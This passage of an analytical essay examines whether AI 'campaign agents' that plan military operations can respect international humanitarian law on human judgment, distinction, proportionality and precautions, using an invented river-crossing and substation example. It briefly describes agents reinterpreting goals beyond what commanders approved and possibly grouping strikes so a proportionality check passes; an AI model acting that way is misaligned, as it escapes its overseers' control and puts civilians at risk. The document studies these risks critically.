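DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) disputes the comparison behind such worries, arguing that people under stress have always made opaque decisions, shaped by fear, poor memory and lack of time. An AI system can record the information it considered and the options it rejected, which may give investigators better evidence than an officer's recollection. This weakens any claim that agents must leave less of a trail than people do, but it answers less of Davidovic's argument. As GCSP notes, researchers still cannot fully explain why language models behave as they do, so a log may record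 an agent's inputs and outputs without explaining the link between them. Even a perfect log would make the agent's reasoning visible only afterwards, and would not add human judgment to the decision.

Davidovic uses an analogy to answer the most intuitive objection, that a human still approves the strike. A police officer tells a prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was seen nearby and that the suspect owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that supports the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor brings charges in good faith. When the mistake comes to light, people will explain it mainly by what the officer left out, even though the prosecutor signed the papers. The agent is in the officer's position. She adds that the person approving an agent's output may be judging whether the agent is working properly, not whether a particular building is a lawful target.

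The analogy works for bad selections, but it may also imply that anyone who relies on other people's selections exercises no judgment. Prosecutors always depend on what the police give them, and commanders on what their intelligence staff give them, yet few people would say that they exercise no judgment. Davidovic can reply that people made the selections in these cases, so human judgment still explains the result even if the commander's does not.

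Those who favour agents in headquarters rely heavily on the final human choice. Jensen and Strohmeyer, in *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, compared three ways of organising a staff around AI agents and preferred an "adaptive" one with continuous feedback between people and machines. American University's *AI is About to Radically Alter Military Command Structures* (2025), an article by the leader of the same research, says the team tested the models on a blockade of Taiwan, missile strikes and an invasion. The agents produce options, which the commander considers, refines and enacts. The Pentagon's AI office supported the study and Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, so he and Jensen had reasons to favour this result. Better options also do not show that the commander's judgment explains the choice, since the agents produced the options. The article warns that many untrained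 users let a model replace their own critical thinking.

The Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed*, which concerns AI in US Army artillery duels, suggests that the law might adapt by expanding commanders' existing duty to assess information in good faith. They would also have to learn how the system works and build it properly into their planning. This would improve approvals when a system does one bounded job, but it would help less with an agent that can reach the substation by a different route each time.

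### Human staffs reinterpret orders too

None of these replies deals with the fact that armies encourage people to do much of what Davidovic fears from agents. Under mission command, a commander states the purpose of an operation and subordinates work out how to achieve it. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* traces the practice to the Prussian *Auftragstaktik* and says that only the intent is centralised, so that subordinates can act as autonomously as possible. A brigade commander whose radio has failed might decide at hour 20 that the railway matters more than the bridges. Nobody would say that the army had lost control, and the law permits mission command. Reinterpreting an order is therefore not enough by itself to remove human control.

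Some officers and researchers conclude that armies should command agents as they command human subordinates. Nichols, a US Air Force cyber officer, has run dozens of agents from his basement since 2023 to buy scarce computer hardware. In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (2026), he regards agents as subordinates who receive intent. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), which shares its main title with Devitt's chapter, separates command (setting the intent) from control (carrying it out locally) and gives AI systems part of the control. Heller (2023) argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare machines with a soldier who perceives accurately and understands rationally, and that real soldiers often do neither.

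The comparison fails over who bears the duties. The duty of precaution falls on whoever plans or decides on an attack, so a brigade commander who picks the substation takes on that duty. The general's judgment may not explain the choice, but the brigade commander's does, and an investigator can question both. When an agent picks the substation, no person has made the choice. Nichols concedes much of this. He writes that ordering a person into a position makes that person answerable, but an agent has no career to end and "no guilty mind to hold". He would put the missing half of the responsibility on the commander. That might settle who takes the blame, but it doesn't get the target verified, because a commander cannot check a substation they have never heard of.

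Human subordinates can also refuse orders, and soldiers have a duty to disobey unlawful ones. In *Autonomous systems, superior orders and manifest unlawfulness*, Walker-Munro examines what happens to that duty when the orders involve autonomous systems. Engineers might build a similar ability to refuse into machines, and SDU's *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons* reports that many people expect better compliance with the law from weapons that can refuse orders. But an agent that could refuse would still bear no duty, and refusal would not help in the river case, where the order was lawful and the problem came from the agent's own goal.

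Mission command also depends on what commanders know about their subordinates. US Army doctrine, as quoted in the Army War College's *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, calls for competent subordinates, mutual trust and shared understanding. Bunker (2020), in *Robotics and Autonomous Systems*, says mission command is only for humans commanding other humans. *Meaningful Human Command* accepts that a machine cannot return trust, but argues that a commander's "confidence" in the machine can take the place of mutual trust.

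Nichols's own evidence suggests that such confidence is hard to earn. He cites tests in which Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, solved a 30-hour robotics task six times out of six but twice failed a ten-second task that a much older model had solved. An officer who can plan a river crossing can presumably read a timetable, but a commander can't assume that an agent that succeeds at a hard task will also succeed at an easy one. Nichols also notes that agents may all run on the same model, so a flaw in one can appear in a thousand, whereas one soldier's lapse does not spread that way. He would start with intelligence and cyber operations, and stop short of lethal force.

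Mission command therefore refutes the version of Davidovic's argument in which any reinterpretation of orders removes human judgment, but not a narrower version. In that version, the law can allow wide delegation between people because each person who receives authority also receives the duties that go with it, whereas an agent receives only the tasks.

### What Davidovic would do about it

She concludes only that some uses of military agents, particularly data fusion and battle management in lethal contexts, cannot be justified "under current and foreseeable conditions". Some other agents may remain compatible with human control. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that the rule of distinction regulates how weapons are used and so cannot support a blanket ban on autonomous weapons. Her conclusion is also about uses, so it is at least the kind of claim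 that Wood's argument allows.

Davidovic thinks a ban on these uses unrealistic, because companies are already building and selling such agents. Her paper leaves open whether states ought to ban them in an ideal world, while her own summary for the auditing company BABL AI goes further and calls a ban the "logical implication" of the argument. Her second-best course has four parts:

- Governments should stop treating human judgment as the central safeguard in places where it can have no real effect. A final sign-off there is "window dressing" and distracts from measures that might work.
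- Armed forces should develop new ways of testing these agents, including attempts to make them fail, trials in realistic conditions and tests of people and agents working together.
- They should require stronger technical oversight, including guardrails and control elements that a language model does not interpret.
- Where human judgment remains, they should set limits on how far it may be from the outcome. The right limit depends on whether its purpose is safety, responsibility, dignity or the stability of institutions.

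Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* shares Davidovic's doubts about operators who approve what they cannot understand, but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. It recommends making the human role a core design principle and building systems that people can audit and intervene in, even if this makes them somewhat slower. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025), which Davidovic cites, also regards agency shared between people and machines as a foundational legal and ethical challenge.

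Davidovic rules these agents out because they fail a requirement of human judgment, but her second-best course is for governments to rely less on that requirement. The two positions are consistent if human judgment is one safeguard among several, which better testing might partly replace. The ICRC, however, regards human judgment as something the law already demands of the people who plan and decide on attacks. If the ICRC is right, Davidovic's tests and guardrails could make the agents less dangerous, but a commander who used one in these roles would still be breaking the law.

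## Can distinction be respected when software chooses the goals that make something a target?

Distinction involves two tasks. Recognition means finding an object of a kind that someone has already decided to attack, such as a tank. Classification means deciding whether an object is a military objective at all. A campaign agent must do both, because each new intermediate goal involves objects nobody had considered when the commander gave the order.

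In wars between states, Wood argues, much of the fighting aims to destroy equipment, so telling lawful targets from unlawful ones is mostly "object recognition". Missiles that home in on radar emissions, for example, need only recognise the signature of a particular kind of equipment. Such weapons make mistakes, and an anti-tank weapon may hit a heavy construction vehicle, but users who know this can keep it away from building sites. The argument works for tanks because a tank is a military objective almost anywhere. Whether a substation is one depends on the circumstances, so even if a camera identified it with perfect accuracy, the commander would still not know whether the law allowed an attack.

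The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has published 43 invented scenarios for discussing such problems. In *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis*, Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina (2026) pose questions about each scenario and leave the legal conclusions to the reader. For one about an enemy convoy, they ask how the military advantage of destroying the vehicles compares with that of denying the enemy the roads. An autonomous weapon sent after the convoy only has to recognise vehicles, but a campaign agent told to delay the convoy would choose between attacking vehicles and roads. If it chose roads, a canal bridge might become the target.

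### The test in Article 52(2)

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) stresses that both conditions of Article 52(2), effective contribution and definite military advantage, apply to "dual-use" objects. Dual-use objects, such as power stations and transport, have both civilian and military functions. Dual-use is not a legal status, so a power station that fails either condition is a civilian object.

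Contribution depends mainly on the enemy. Article 52(2) names four ways in which an object can contribute:

- by its nature, like a tank or an ammunition depot;
- by its location, like a bridge on the reserves' route;
- by its purpose, meaning the use the enemy intends for it, like a ferry terminal that the enemy plans to take over for its armour;
- by its use, like a passenger railway that now carries troops.

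A substation would normally qualify as a military objective only through its use or purpose, so the agent needs evidence of how the enemy is using the electricity or intends to use it.

Military advantage depends on the attacker. Lawyers generally read "definite" as excluding hypothetical benefits, and a purely political or economic gain is not a military one. In another UNIDIR scenario, a state considers bombing a drone factory deep inside enemy territory for "campaign-level effects rather than immediate tactical advantage". Persi Paoli and colleagues let users vary the facts, for example by giving the enemy spare capacity elsewhere. If other factories could replace the lost drones within days, it would be hard to call the advantage definite. A campaign agent would probably propose many targets like this one, because it looks for effects on the whole campaign, which are often several causal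 steps removed from the attack.

States also disagree about what counts as a military objective. Michael Schmitt, a law professor at the US Naval War College, defends autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law: A Reply to the Critics* (2013). He reports that the United States accepts Article 52(2)'s definition but extends it to objects that sustain the enemy's war effort, such as oil exports. He considers this dispute the same for autonomous weapons as for any others, but it matters more in practice for a campaign agent. Software that looks for an enemy's weak points has to apply one reading of the definition, which software that only hunts tanks does not. Two allies using the same agent might therefore need it to produce different target lists.

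The agent must also decide how much of a site to treat as a single object. In UNIDIR's energy-complex scenario, the site has storage tanks, toxic chemicals and civilian staff still at work, but the only authorised target is one command building. At the river, if one transformer fed the railway and another fed the hospital, only the railway transformer could be a military objective. If a single transformer fed both, the whole transformer could be a military objective, and the harm to the hospital would count in the separate weighing of civilian harm.

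Campaign agents may increase the number of dual-use objects, since a data centre that runs one side's agent would be an obvious candidate for the other side's target list. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that armed forces' growing reliance on commercial cloud computing and AI models could make these lawful targets, and recommends treaties or norms that define when this happens.

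### Can a new plan create a new target?

Military advantage depends on what the attacker is trying to do, so a change of plan can change what the attacker may lawfully hit. This is equally true when a human commander changes the plan, but a campaign agent writes the plan and then looks for advantages under it. If advantage were the only condition for a lawful target, a capable agent could probably justify attacking almost any object by devising a plan that the object's destruction would help.

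The contribution condition mostly prevents an agent from turning something into a target by changing its own goals. If an agent rewrites its plan, the enemy still uses a railway in the same way. Location is a partial exception. A bridge far from the fighting may contribute nothing to the enemy's defence until the attacker decides to advance towards it, so a new plan can sometimes affect contribution as well as advantage. This exception seems narrower for a substation, because its military importance usually comes from what it powers.

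Whether the substation in the river example is a military objective depends on facts that the example has so far left open.

| Situation | Effective contribution? | Definite advantage? | Military objective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 10: the reserves travel by road and the trains carry only civilians | No, unless the enemy intends to use the railway | No | No |
| Hour 10: trains already carry ammunition to enemy troops at the river, while the agent plans to bomb the bridges | Yes, by use | Probably, since less ammunition would reach the troops, although this does little to stop the reserves | Probably |
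| Hour 20: the reserves board electric trains bound for another crossing | Yes, by use | Yes, if cutting the power would delay them | Yes |
| Hour 20: the agent mistakes evacuation trains for troop trains | No | No | No |
| Hour 80: trains still carry troops, but the commander no longer needs to keep them from crossing | Yes, by use | Only if a current plan supplies another reason | Not for the old reason |

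If the trains carried only civilians at hour 10 and soldiers at hour 20, the enemy's decision to move soldiers by rail made the substation a possible target, and the agent's new goal was only a response to that decision. If the agent had switched from bridges to the railway while the trains still carried only civilians, perhaps because of the random variation that Richard and colleagues describe, the substation would have remained a civilian object.

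The plan has more influence in the ammunition case. Article 52(2) does not limit the attacker to the advantage that the current order is meant to gain, and slowing the enemy's supplies would help under many plans. But bombing the substation might achieve nothing if the enemy had enough diesel locomotives to keep the trains moving. An agent would need to check whether it did before hour 20 and again afterwards.

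The military advantage of attacking an object can also expire. Once the 72 hours are over, an agent that keeps pursuing its railway goal might attack an object that was a lawful target the day before but no longer is. The same could happen at hour 40 if another strike had already cut the line. In the drone-factory scenario, Persi Paoli and colleagues ask whether the weapon or human operators would determine if the factory remains a military objective "through time". For a campaign agent, that question would arise about every object on the list whenever the plan changed.

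### Limits that a new plan cannot move

Under Article 52(3), an attacker who doubts whether a normally civilian object, such as a house or school, is being put to military use must presume that it is not. The article does not mention doubt about the military advantage of attacking the object, but an attacker who cannot identify a definite advantage has not met Article 52(2).

The law does not require certainty. Schmitt, writing about the parallel presumption for people, says an attacker must hold back when the doubt would make a reasonable attacker hesitate in similar circumstances. The factors include the information available, the safety of the attacker's own forces, the value of the target and the chance of a later opportunity. He acknowledges that a standard based on human reasonableness is hard to translate into software.

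A campaign agent also sets the value of the target. If it calculates that stopping trains will decide the battle, it could attack them despite greater doubt about who is on board. Armed forces could reduce this risk by fixing the required level of certainty for each type of object in advance, so that the agent could not lower it by changing its priorities.

Some objects have special protection that an ordinary military advantage cannot remove. In UNIDIR's dam scenario, the enemy has put a command post inside a hydroelectric dam and mobile air-defence missiles on top. Either would ordinarily be a military objective. But Article 56 generally forbids attacks on dams, or on military objectives at or near them, if the attack may release the water and cause severe civilian losses. The exceptions are narrow and depend on how the enemy uses the dam, so they would not apply just because an agent gave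 the command post a higher priority.

Article 56 covers dams, dykes and nuclear power stations, so it would not protect the substation. The hospital is protected separately, but that protection does not extend to every object that supplies it. Engineers could give an agent a no-strike list of hospitals and dams, which is probably the easiest part of distinction to automate. The outdated maps in the Minab case suggest that the list must be kept current.

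The law has no equivalent of the advantage condition for people. Civilians are protected from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities", treaty wording that *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* applies to cyber operations. An agent trying to stop rail traffic might calculate that killing a few train dispatchers would work better than bombing a transformer. The dispatchers would still be lawful targets only if they took a direct part in hostilities, and running a railway that soldiers also use would not normally count. Persi Paoli and colleagues raise a similar problem in the drone-factory scenario when they ask whether designers would program the weapon to treat factory workers as taking a direct part in hostilities.

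### Which intermediate goals are attacks?

Article 52(2) limits attacks, which Article 49 defines as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Whether a goal such as "stop rail traffic" involves an attack depends on the method the agent chooses. Bombing the substation is an attack, but jamming the railway's radio normally is not, because it involves no violence. Schmitt notes that the United States already had an autonomous jamming system in 2013, an air-launched decoy that jams enemy radar as it flies a preprogrammed route.

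Deleting data is harder to classify. Schmitt follows the *Tallinn Manual*, an expert study of the law on cyber warfare, in treating a cyber operation as an attack only if it causes injury or physical damage. On that view, erasing the railway's timetable would not be an attack, but altering signals so that trains collided would be. The ICRC also treats an operation designed to disable a computer network as an attack, even if it causes no physical damage.

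Blocking supplies also depends on the method. Shelling supply trucks is an attack, whereas parking obstacles across a road usually isn't.

Operations that fall short of an attack still have legal limits. Article 57 requires constant care to spare civilians in all military operations. The law prohibits starving civilians as a method of warfare, whether by burning their food or by stopping it at a roadblock. The parties must also respect medical units, which means more than not attacking them, so an agent that erased a hospital's patient records could break the law even if the deletion was not an attack. Article 48 allows the parties to direct their "operations" only against military objectives, but lawyers disagree about whether this word covers non-violent operations.

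At the river, the agent might open the substation's circuit breakers through a computer network, leaving the transformers intact, instead of bombing the substation. But if it was foreseeable that patients would die when the power failed, the operation would arguably count as an attack, and Article 52(2) would apply. The agent would have to assess the effects on the hospital before it could determine which rules governed its plan.

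Engineers could create a loophole if they applied the military-objective test only to goals that the agent had labelled as attacks. The agent might then favour cyber operations because fewer of them would fail the test. Some of these operations would spare civilians an explosion, but others could cut off their water or electricity for longer than a bomb would.

### Unlawful weapons and unlawful uses

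Schmitt was replying to *Losing Humanity*, a 2012 report in which Human Rights Watch called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. He objected that it confuses weapons that are unlawful in themselves, such as biological weapons, with lawful weapons that people use unlawfully, such as a rifle fired at a civilian. For example, Iraq could lawfully have used the inaccurate SCUD missiles it fired in the 1990–91 Gulf War against troops in open desert, but not against cities, where they could not reliably hit any particular military objective.

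Schmitt argues that the rule against weapons that cannot be aimed at a military objective makes a weapon unlawful in itself only if, given its intended use, it could never be used discriminately. Even a weapon that cannot tell a tank from a tractor could pass this test, because an armed force might use it against a tank formation in a remote desert. He therefore thinks very few autonomous weapons would be unlawful in themselves. He adds that human control does not guarantee distinction. When the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's computers correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack.

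His reply assumes that autonomous weapons "will only attack targets meeting predetermined criteria" in an area that human operators have set. The first part of that assumption doesn't hold for a campaign agent, which develops new criteria as it plans. That alone would not make every campaign agent unlawful. One that directed attacks only at warships, far from any shipping lane, might easily pass Schmitt's test.

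Another of Schmitt's examples suggests a stricter result for most campaign agents. He writes that a weapon designed to attack people in cities is indiscriminate in itself unless it can tell combatants from civilians. By extension, a campaign agent designed for a theatre full of railways and power grids would have to classify dual-use objects reliably or have limits that kept it away from them. This treats the agent and the weapons it directs as one system. Schmitt did not consider such a system, but his reasoning about intended use seems to fit it.

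Wood reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that autonomous weapons do not attack, because an attack is an act and these weapons only "execute processes" for the people who deploy them. In his example, a commander can hit an enemy headquarters in a city with a bomb or an armed drone. Five to ten civilians usually work in the building. The bomb would kill everyone inside, while the drone would probably kill three to five civilians because it sometimes mistakes brooms for rifles. Wood says the drone's mistakes do not violate distinction, since the commander directed it at the headquarters, a military objective. He argues that the law would even require the commander to use the drone because it is the less harmful weapon.

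*Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) also argues against calling autonomous weapons agents, on the grounds that a definition requiring real agency would apply only to science fiction. Both arguments use "agent" in a philosophical or legal sense, which software need not meet to count as a campaign agent.

Extending Wood's argument to campaign agents creates a problem. If the attack is the human act of deployment, it took place when the commander gave the 72-hour order. But Article 51 requires an attack to be directed at a specific military objective, and nobody had the substation in mind at that point. The commander had in mind the reserves, which are a different object. If the attack instead took place when the agent ordered the strike, then on Wood's account no human act at that moment could be the attack.

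Wood could reply that a commander directs an attack by setting limits on what the system may select. He accepts that some weapons may select targets under open criteria, provided they are predictable enough for the mission. This is a good reply if the commander told the agent it could attack bridges, railways and their power supply within 50 kilometres. It is much weaker if the order stated only an aim, because a commander who could not say what kinds of object the agent might choose has hardly directed an attack at any of them.

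The purpose of a deployment can change in ordinary operations too. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* gives the example of armed drones sent out only to observe, which then find enemy positions and receive permission to strike. Human overseers make that change, so a person has made a new decision about force, which nobody did at hour 20.

### Does classification need human judgement?

*Losing Humanity* claimed that fully autonomous weapons could not tell soldiers from civilians and would lack the human qualities needed to assess a person's intentions. This is mainly an argument about recognition, and better technology has weakened it. Wood points out that the law protects soldiers who clearly express an intention to surrender, so an attacker does not have to guess what they intend. Machines can recognise raised hands and abandoned rifles. But he also lists cases in which an observer can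 learn little from appearance, such as when a civilian uses a mobile phone to direct mortar fire.

The argument from context applies more directly to a campaign agent. Kwik (2026), in the Brussels presentation *Risks to IHL Compliance*, describes how hard it is to turn abstract legal rules into technical specifications, especially when many developers lack legal expertise. He lists dependence on context as a separate problem. Developers cannot score "definite military advantage" the way they score tank recognition on a set of test images, because whether attacking a substation offers such an advantage may change between morning and afternoon.

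Afina (2024), in *Combat Code Compliance*, favours building legal compliance into targeting AI before deployment, through the choice of data and system design. That could help an agent learn what evidence shows military use of a railway. It would help less with judging the military advantage of attacking the railway, because that depends on a campaign plan the agent will write after it has been trained.

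None of this rules out a future agent that assesses intelligence about the railway more accurately than a tired officer. Even then, the ICRC's demand for human judgement would still stand, and states have accepted part of it. In 2019 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons, agreed by consensus that human judgement is essential to ensuring that the use of autonomous weapons complies with IHL. They did not agree that a human must judge each object. Persi Paoli and colleagues interpret "judgement" as covering the whole process that leads to the use of force, from system design to decisions about when and how to use it.

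On that broad reading, people could do much of the classification beforehand. They might decide that railway power supplies can be targets when troops are using the line, and leave the agent to determine whether they are, which is closer to recognition. Military advantage would still be hard to settle beforehand, because it depends on "the circumstances ruling at the time" and because the agent might change the plan that made the attack advantageous.

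It is also unclear whose knowledge counts. Wood cites the Rendulic rule, from a war crimes trial after the Second World War, under which courts judge those who plan, authorise or carry out military action on the information reasonably available to them at the time. Suppose the reserves really had boarded the trains, but only the agent had put the reports together. The substation would meet both conditions of Article 52(2), yet no person would have assessed whether it did. If distinction concerns only the object, the strike would be lawful on this point, but on the ICRC's view it would still be unlawful.

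## Can proportionality and precautions be applied to a plan that keeps changing?

Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I forbids an attack, even on a military objective, if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Article 57 requires the people who plan attacks to apply this test. A campaign agent complicates the test because it can change an attack's purpose after a person has weighed the expected harm against the anticipated advantage.

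Courts judge proportionality by an objective standard. Its best-known wording comes from *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galić* (2003), in which the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) tried a Bosnian Serb general. The judges asked whether "a reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator", using the available information sensibly, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Military lawyers usually call this person the reasonable commander.

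An agent may hold thousands of reports that its commander has never read. If the commander could have learned about the hospital's power supply by typing a question to the agent, a court might well treat that information as available. The standard could therefore be stricter for commanders who use agents.

### Why the law sets no ratio

Civilian deaths and military advantage have no common unit of measurement. Anderson, Reisner and Waxman (2014), in *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call the comparison "apples and oranges". They say there is a general sense that people can recognise excessive civilian harm in truly gross cases, but no accepted formula for the rest. Some military lawyers instead compare new cases with earlier ones.

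A fixed ratio would not work, because the same target has more military value at some times than at others. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, give the example of a strike on a command facility that would kill five civilians. Destroying the facility brings more advantage early in a war than when the enemy is close to defeat. Similarly, a tank that is firing on friendly troops matters more than one far from the front.

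Software can already help estimate civilian harm. The US military's collateral damage estimation method accounts for a weapon's precision and blast, the attack tactics, the structure of nearby buildings and the chance that civilians are inside. The estimate determines how senior the approving officer must be. That officer still has to weigh the expected civilian deaths against the military advantage, which the method does not measure.

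A campaign agent that ranks whole plans has to weigh military advantage against civilian harm. If one plan delays the enemy ten hours longer than another but kills six more civilians, the agent needs an exchange rate between hours and lives to rank them. Engineers might write that rate into the software, in which case a person has at least chosen it. In an agent built on a language model, the rate might be only implicit in what the model learned, and might differ from one run to the next. The commander would then be choosing among plans ranked by a value judgement that no person had made.

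The advantage must also be "concrete and direct". Gisel's *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities* summarises a 2016 meeting of about 20 experts, one of whom proposed that "direct" should mean one causal step from the attack to the advantage. Several others rejected this, saying that commanders look at the entire situation. The dispute matters for campaign agents because they would often find targets at the start of long causal chains. For example, bombing a substation could stop the trains, which would strand enemy reserves and keep them from crossing a river.

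Gisel also cites commentators who say that the people planning and carrying out an attack must be able to state its advantage clearly, which a commander who has never heard of the substation cannot do.

### One strike or the whole operation?

When they ratified the Protocol, ten states, including Australia, France, Germany and the United Kingdom, declared that they would judge the advantage of an attack "as a whole", and not only of isolated parts. A common example is the Allied bombing around the Pas de Calais in 1944. Destroying one bridge there did little to help the troops who would land in Normandy, but together the raids were meant to convince the Germans that the landing would come at Calais.

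The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes a disproportionate attack a war crime only if the harm is "clearly excessive" in relation to the "overall" advantage. The court's Elements of Crimes add that this advantage may arise at a different time or place from the attack. According to the ICRC, the word "overall" did not change existing law, but some scholars have warned that it invites abuse. The Elements also require that the perpetrator could foresee the advantage, so a commander might be unable to rely on an advantage that appeared only in the agent's plan.

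People who favour judging the whole operation point out that military effects combine. Closing one of six crossings may do nothing to stop an army unless the other five are closed too. They add that an officer responsible for one sortie cannot see the combined effect, and that a coordinated operation might stall if every participant assessed proportionality separately.

The argument for judging each strike separately is that very few death tolls will look excessive if the military advantage they are weighed against is victory in the war. In the Galić case, the prosecution asked the judges to assess each shelling and sniping incident separately, and Gisel reports that they did so for at least one, in which shells hit a football tournament in the Sarajevo neighbourhood of Dobrinja. The crowd of about 200 included many soldiers but also numerous children, and a majority of the judges held that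 an attacker would clearly have expected excessive harm to civilians.

The experts at the 2016 meeting leaned towards a position between these. They agreed that the "whole" must be a finite operation with defined limits, and some suggested that the relevant advantage is what the specific attack offers in the light of that operation. This reading seems the most defensible because it counts only what a strike on a bridge adds to the plan.

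Proportionality is harder to apply when the plan has no fixed limits. A human staff's operation usually has an order that says what it includes, whereas a campaign agent adds and drops strikes as it goes. The agent also decides which strikes belong together, which affects the military advantage weighed against civilian harm. It could group one strike expected to harm many civilians with five expected to harm fewer, so that the total looked acceptable. An agent trained to produce plans that pass a proportionality check might learn which groupings pass without any intention to deceive.

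### Six strikes and a hospital

An invented example shows how much the choice of unit matters. At hour 20 of the river operation, with 52 hours remaining, the agent proposes strikes on two bridges, a ferry landing, a road tunnel, a railway junction and the substation. It estimates that each strike will kill four civilians immediately. Any single strike would delay the reserves by two hours, because they would switch to another route. All six would delay them by 52 hours, and the five without the substation by 44. The substation strike would also cut power to a hospital, which would later kill 18 patients.

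The law does not say how many deaths are acceptable, so the fourth column gives the assumed judgement of one reasonable commander.

| What the commander weighs | Expected civilian deaths | Expected delay | Most deaths the commander would accept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each strike alone, immediate deaths only | 4 | 2 hours | 2 | Excessive |
| All six strikes, immediate deaths only | 24 | 52 hours | 30 | Not excessive |
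| All six strikes, with the hospital deaths | 42 | 52 hours | 30 | Excessive |
| The substation strike as an addition to the other five, with the hospital deaths | 22 | 8 more hours | 6 | Excessive |
| The other five strikes | 20 | 44 hours | 25 | Not excessive |

None of the strikes could go ahead if the commander judged each one separately, but all of them could if the commander judged them together and counted only the immediate deaths. If the commander also counts the hospital patients, the operation fails the proportionality test because of the substation, as the fourth row shows.

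Another reasonable commander might accept 45 deaths for a delay of 52 hours. That commander would then judge the six strikes proportionate as a group, even with the hospital deaths included. The substation strike accounts for more than half of the deaths and less than a sixth of the delay, but the commander would see this only by assessing it separately.

The hospital deaths count because Article 51(5)(b) requires the advantage to be "direct" but does not require the same of the harm. The prevailing view is therefore that an attacker must include indirect harm that a reasonable person could foresee, with no fixed time limit, though lawyers are less sure how remote the harm can be before it no longer counts. A patient who dies five days later because a ventilator stopped would count, even if the substation was a lawful target.

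A capable agent might help its user foresee more of an attack's effects. Software that can work out how a power cut stops trains could probably also work out how it stops ventilators, and a commander with such a tool would struggle to argue that the deaths were unforeseeable. But an agent ordered to stop the reserves might not check for those deaths, because it has a reason to model the railway closely and no obvious reason to model the hospital, unless its designers or the commander ask for that too.

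The chance that the agent will change its plan also affects the expected military advantage. Most of the experts at the 2016 meeting linked "concrete" to the likelihood of success, and some thought that a less likely advantage should count for less. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that the agent will abandon the plan after three strikes that have killed 12 people and delayed the reserves by six hours. Excluding the hospital, the expected result is 19.2 deaths and 33.6 hours of delay, or 0.57 deaths per hour, compared with 0.46 if the agent were certain to finish. A commander who uses an agent because it changes course quickly is therefore less justified in counting on the full advantage of any plan it proposes.

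### Who plans an attack when software does the planning?

Article 57 places its main planning duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". States disagreed about how far down the ranks these duties should reach. Switzerland and Austria declared that junior commanders could not be expected to take every precaution, although Switzerland withdrew its reservation in 2005. A very large majority of delegations at the treaty conference wanted the rule to cover subordinate officers who must make serious decisions in close combat. Gisel cites a commentary that applies the duties at "whatever level the regulated functions are being performed". With a campaign agent, software performs much of this work, so there is no person at that level to bear the duty.

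*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a 2021 study by Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes two views on who is responsible when autonomous weapons are used. Some states and experts place responsibility on one person, usually the commander who authorises the weapon's launch. Others spread it across everyone in the chain of command who contributes to targeting. Critics of the second view say it leaves nobody fully responsible. Its defenders reply that armed forces already share decisions in this way, and that sharing them works if the chain of command makes clear who decides what.

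Article 57 places the duty to verify targets on those who "plan or decide upon" an attack. The commander who gave the 72-hour order did not plan the strike on the substation, but arguably did decide upon the attacks that the order would produce. If so, the commander has a duty to verify a target they do not know about.

Article 57 requires only feasible precautions, which many states define as those that are "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances. A human check may be impossible at the speed of the software, but this seems a weak defence for a commander who chose a system that runs faster than people can check it. Schmitt and Thurnher argue that the law forbids an autonomous weapon if a human-controlled one would harm fewer civilians without lowering the chance of success or putting its operator at significant risk. By extension, a commander would have to ask whether human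 planners, or an agent that waits for approval, could achieve the same result while harming fewer civilians.

Anderson and colleagues expected commanders to remain in charge of precautions. They argued that most precautions belong to the planning of an operation, above the level of any individual weapon, and thought that a machine separated from all that planning was "a long way away, if not entirely fanciful". Their argument works for a drone that carries out one part of a human plan, but not for a campaign agent, which has taken over the planning. Anderson and colleagues did warn that precautions might be the hardest targeting rule for autonomous systems to meet where civilians are present.

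An agent might do better than people at one precaution, the duty in Article 57(3) to attack the target that puts civilians at least risk when several offer a similar military advantage. In an example very close to the river case, Schmitt and Thurnher say an autonomous weapon could not lawfully attack electrical substations if attacking transmission lines was feasible, would achieve the same objective and would put civilians at less risk. A campaign agent could search the whole grid for a line that feeds the railway but not the hospital, comparing far more options than a human staff has time for.

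But which options are "similar" depends on the goal. If a cut line takes three days to repair, cutting it holds the reserves for 52 hours as well as wrecking a substation would. If the agent later decides to close the railway for a month, cutting the line no longer offers a similar advantage, so the agent no longer has a safer option.

### Calling off a strike at machine speed

Article 57(2)(b) requires an attack to be called off once it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful. Unlike the planning duties, this duty is not assigned to anyone in particular. It presumably binds anyone who can stop the attack, but the text does not specify to whom the unlawfulness must be apparent. If a report reached the agent but no officer saw it, a commander could claim that nothing had become apparent. Accepting that claim would reward commanders for not looking, and the Galić standard of reasonable use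 of information counts against it.

Anderson and colleagues accept that a fully autonomous weapon would probably have to be able to break off or change an attack, perhaps even during launch. Speed is an advantage here. If a passenger train stops beside the substation while a missile is on its way, software might divert the missile in a second, while a duty officer might need several minutes to read the report and react.

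An attack can become disproportionate even if the danger to civilians has not changed. If the strike on the railway junction has already stopped the trains, bombing the substation would kill civilians for little or no military gain. Each revision of the plan therefore calls for a new assessment of every pending strike.

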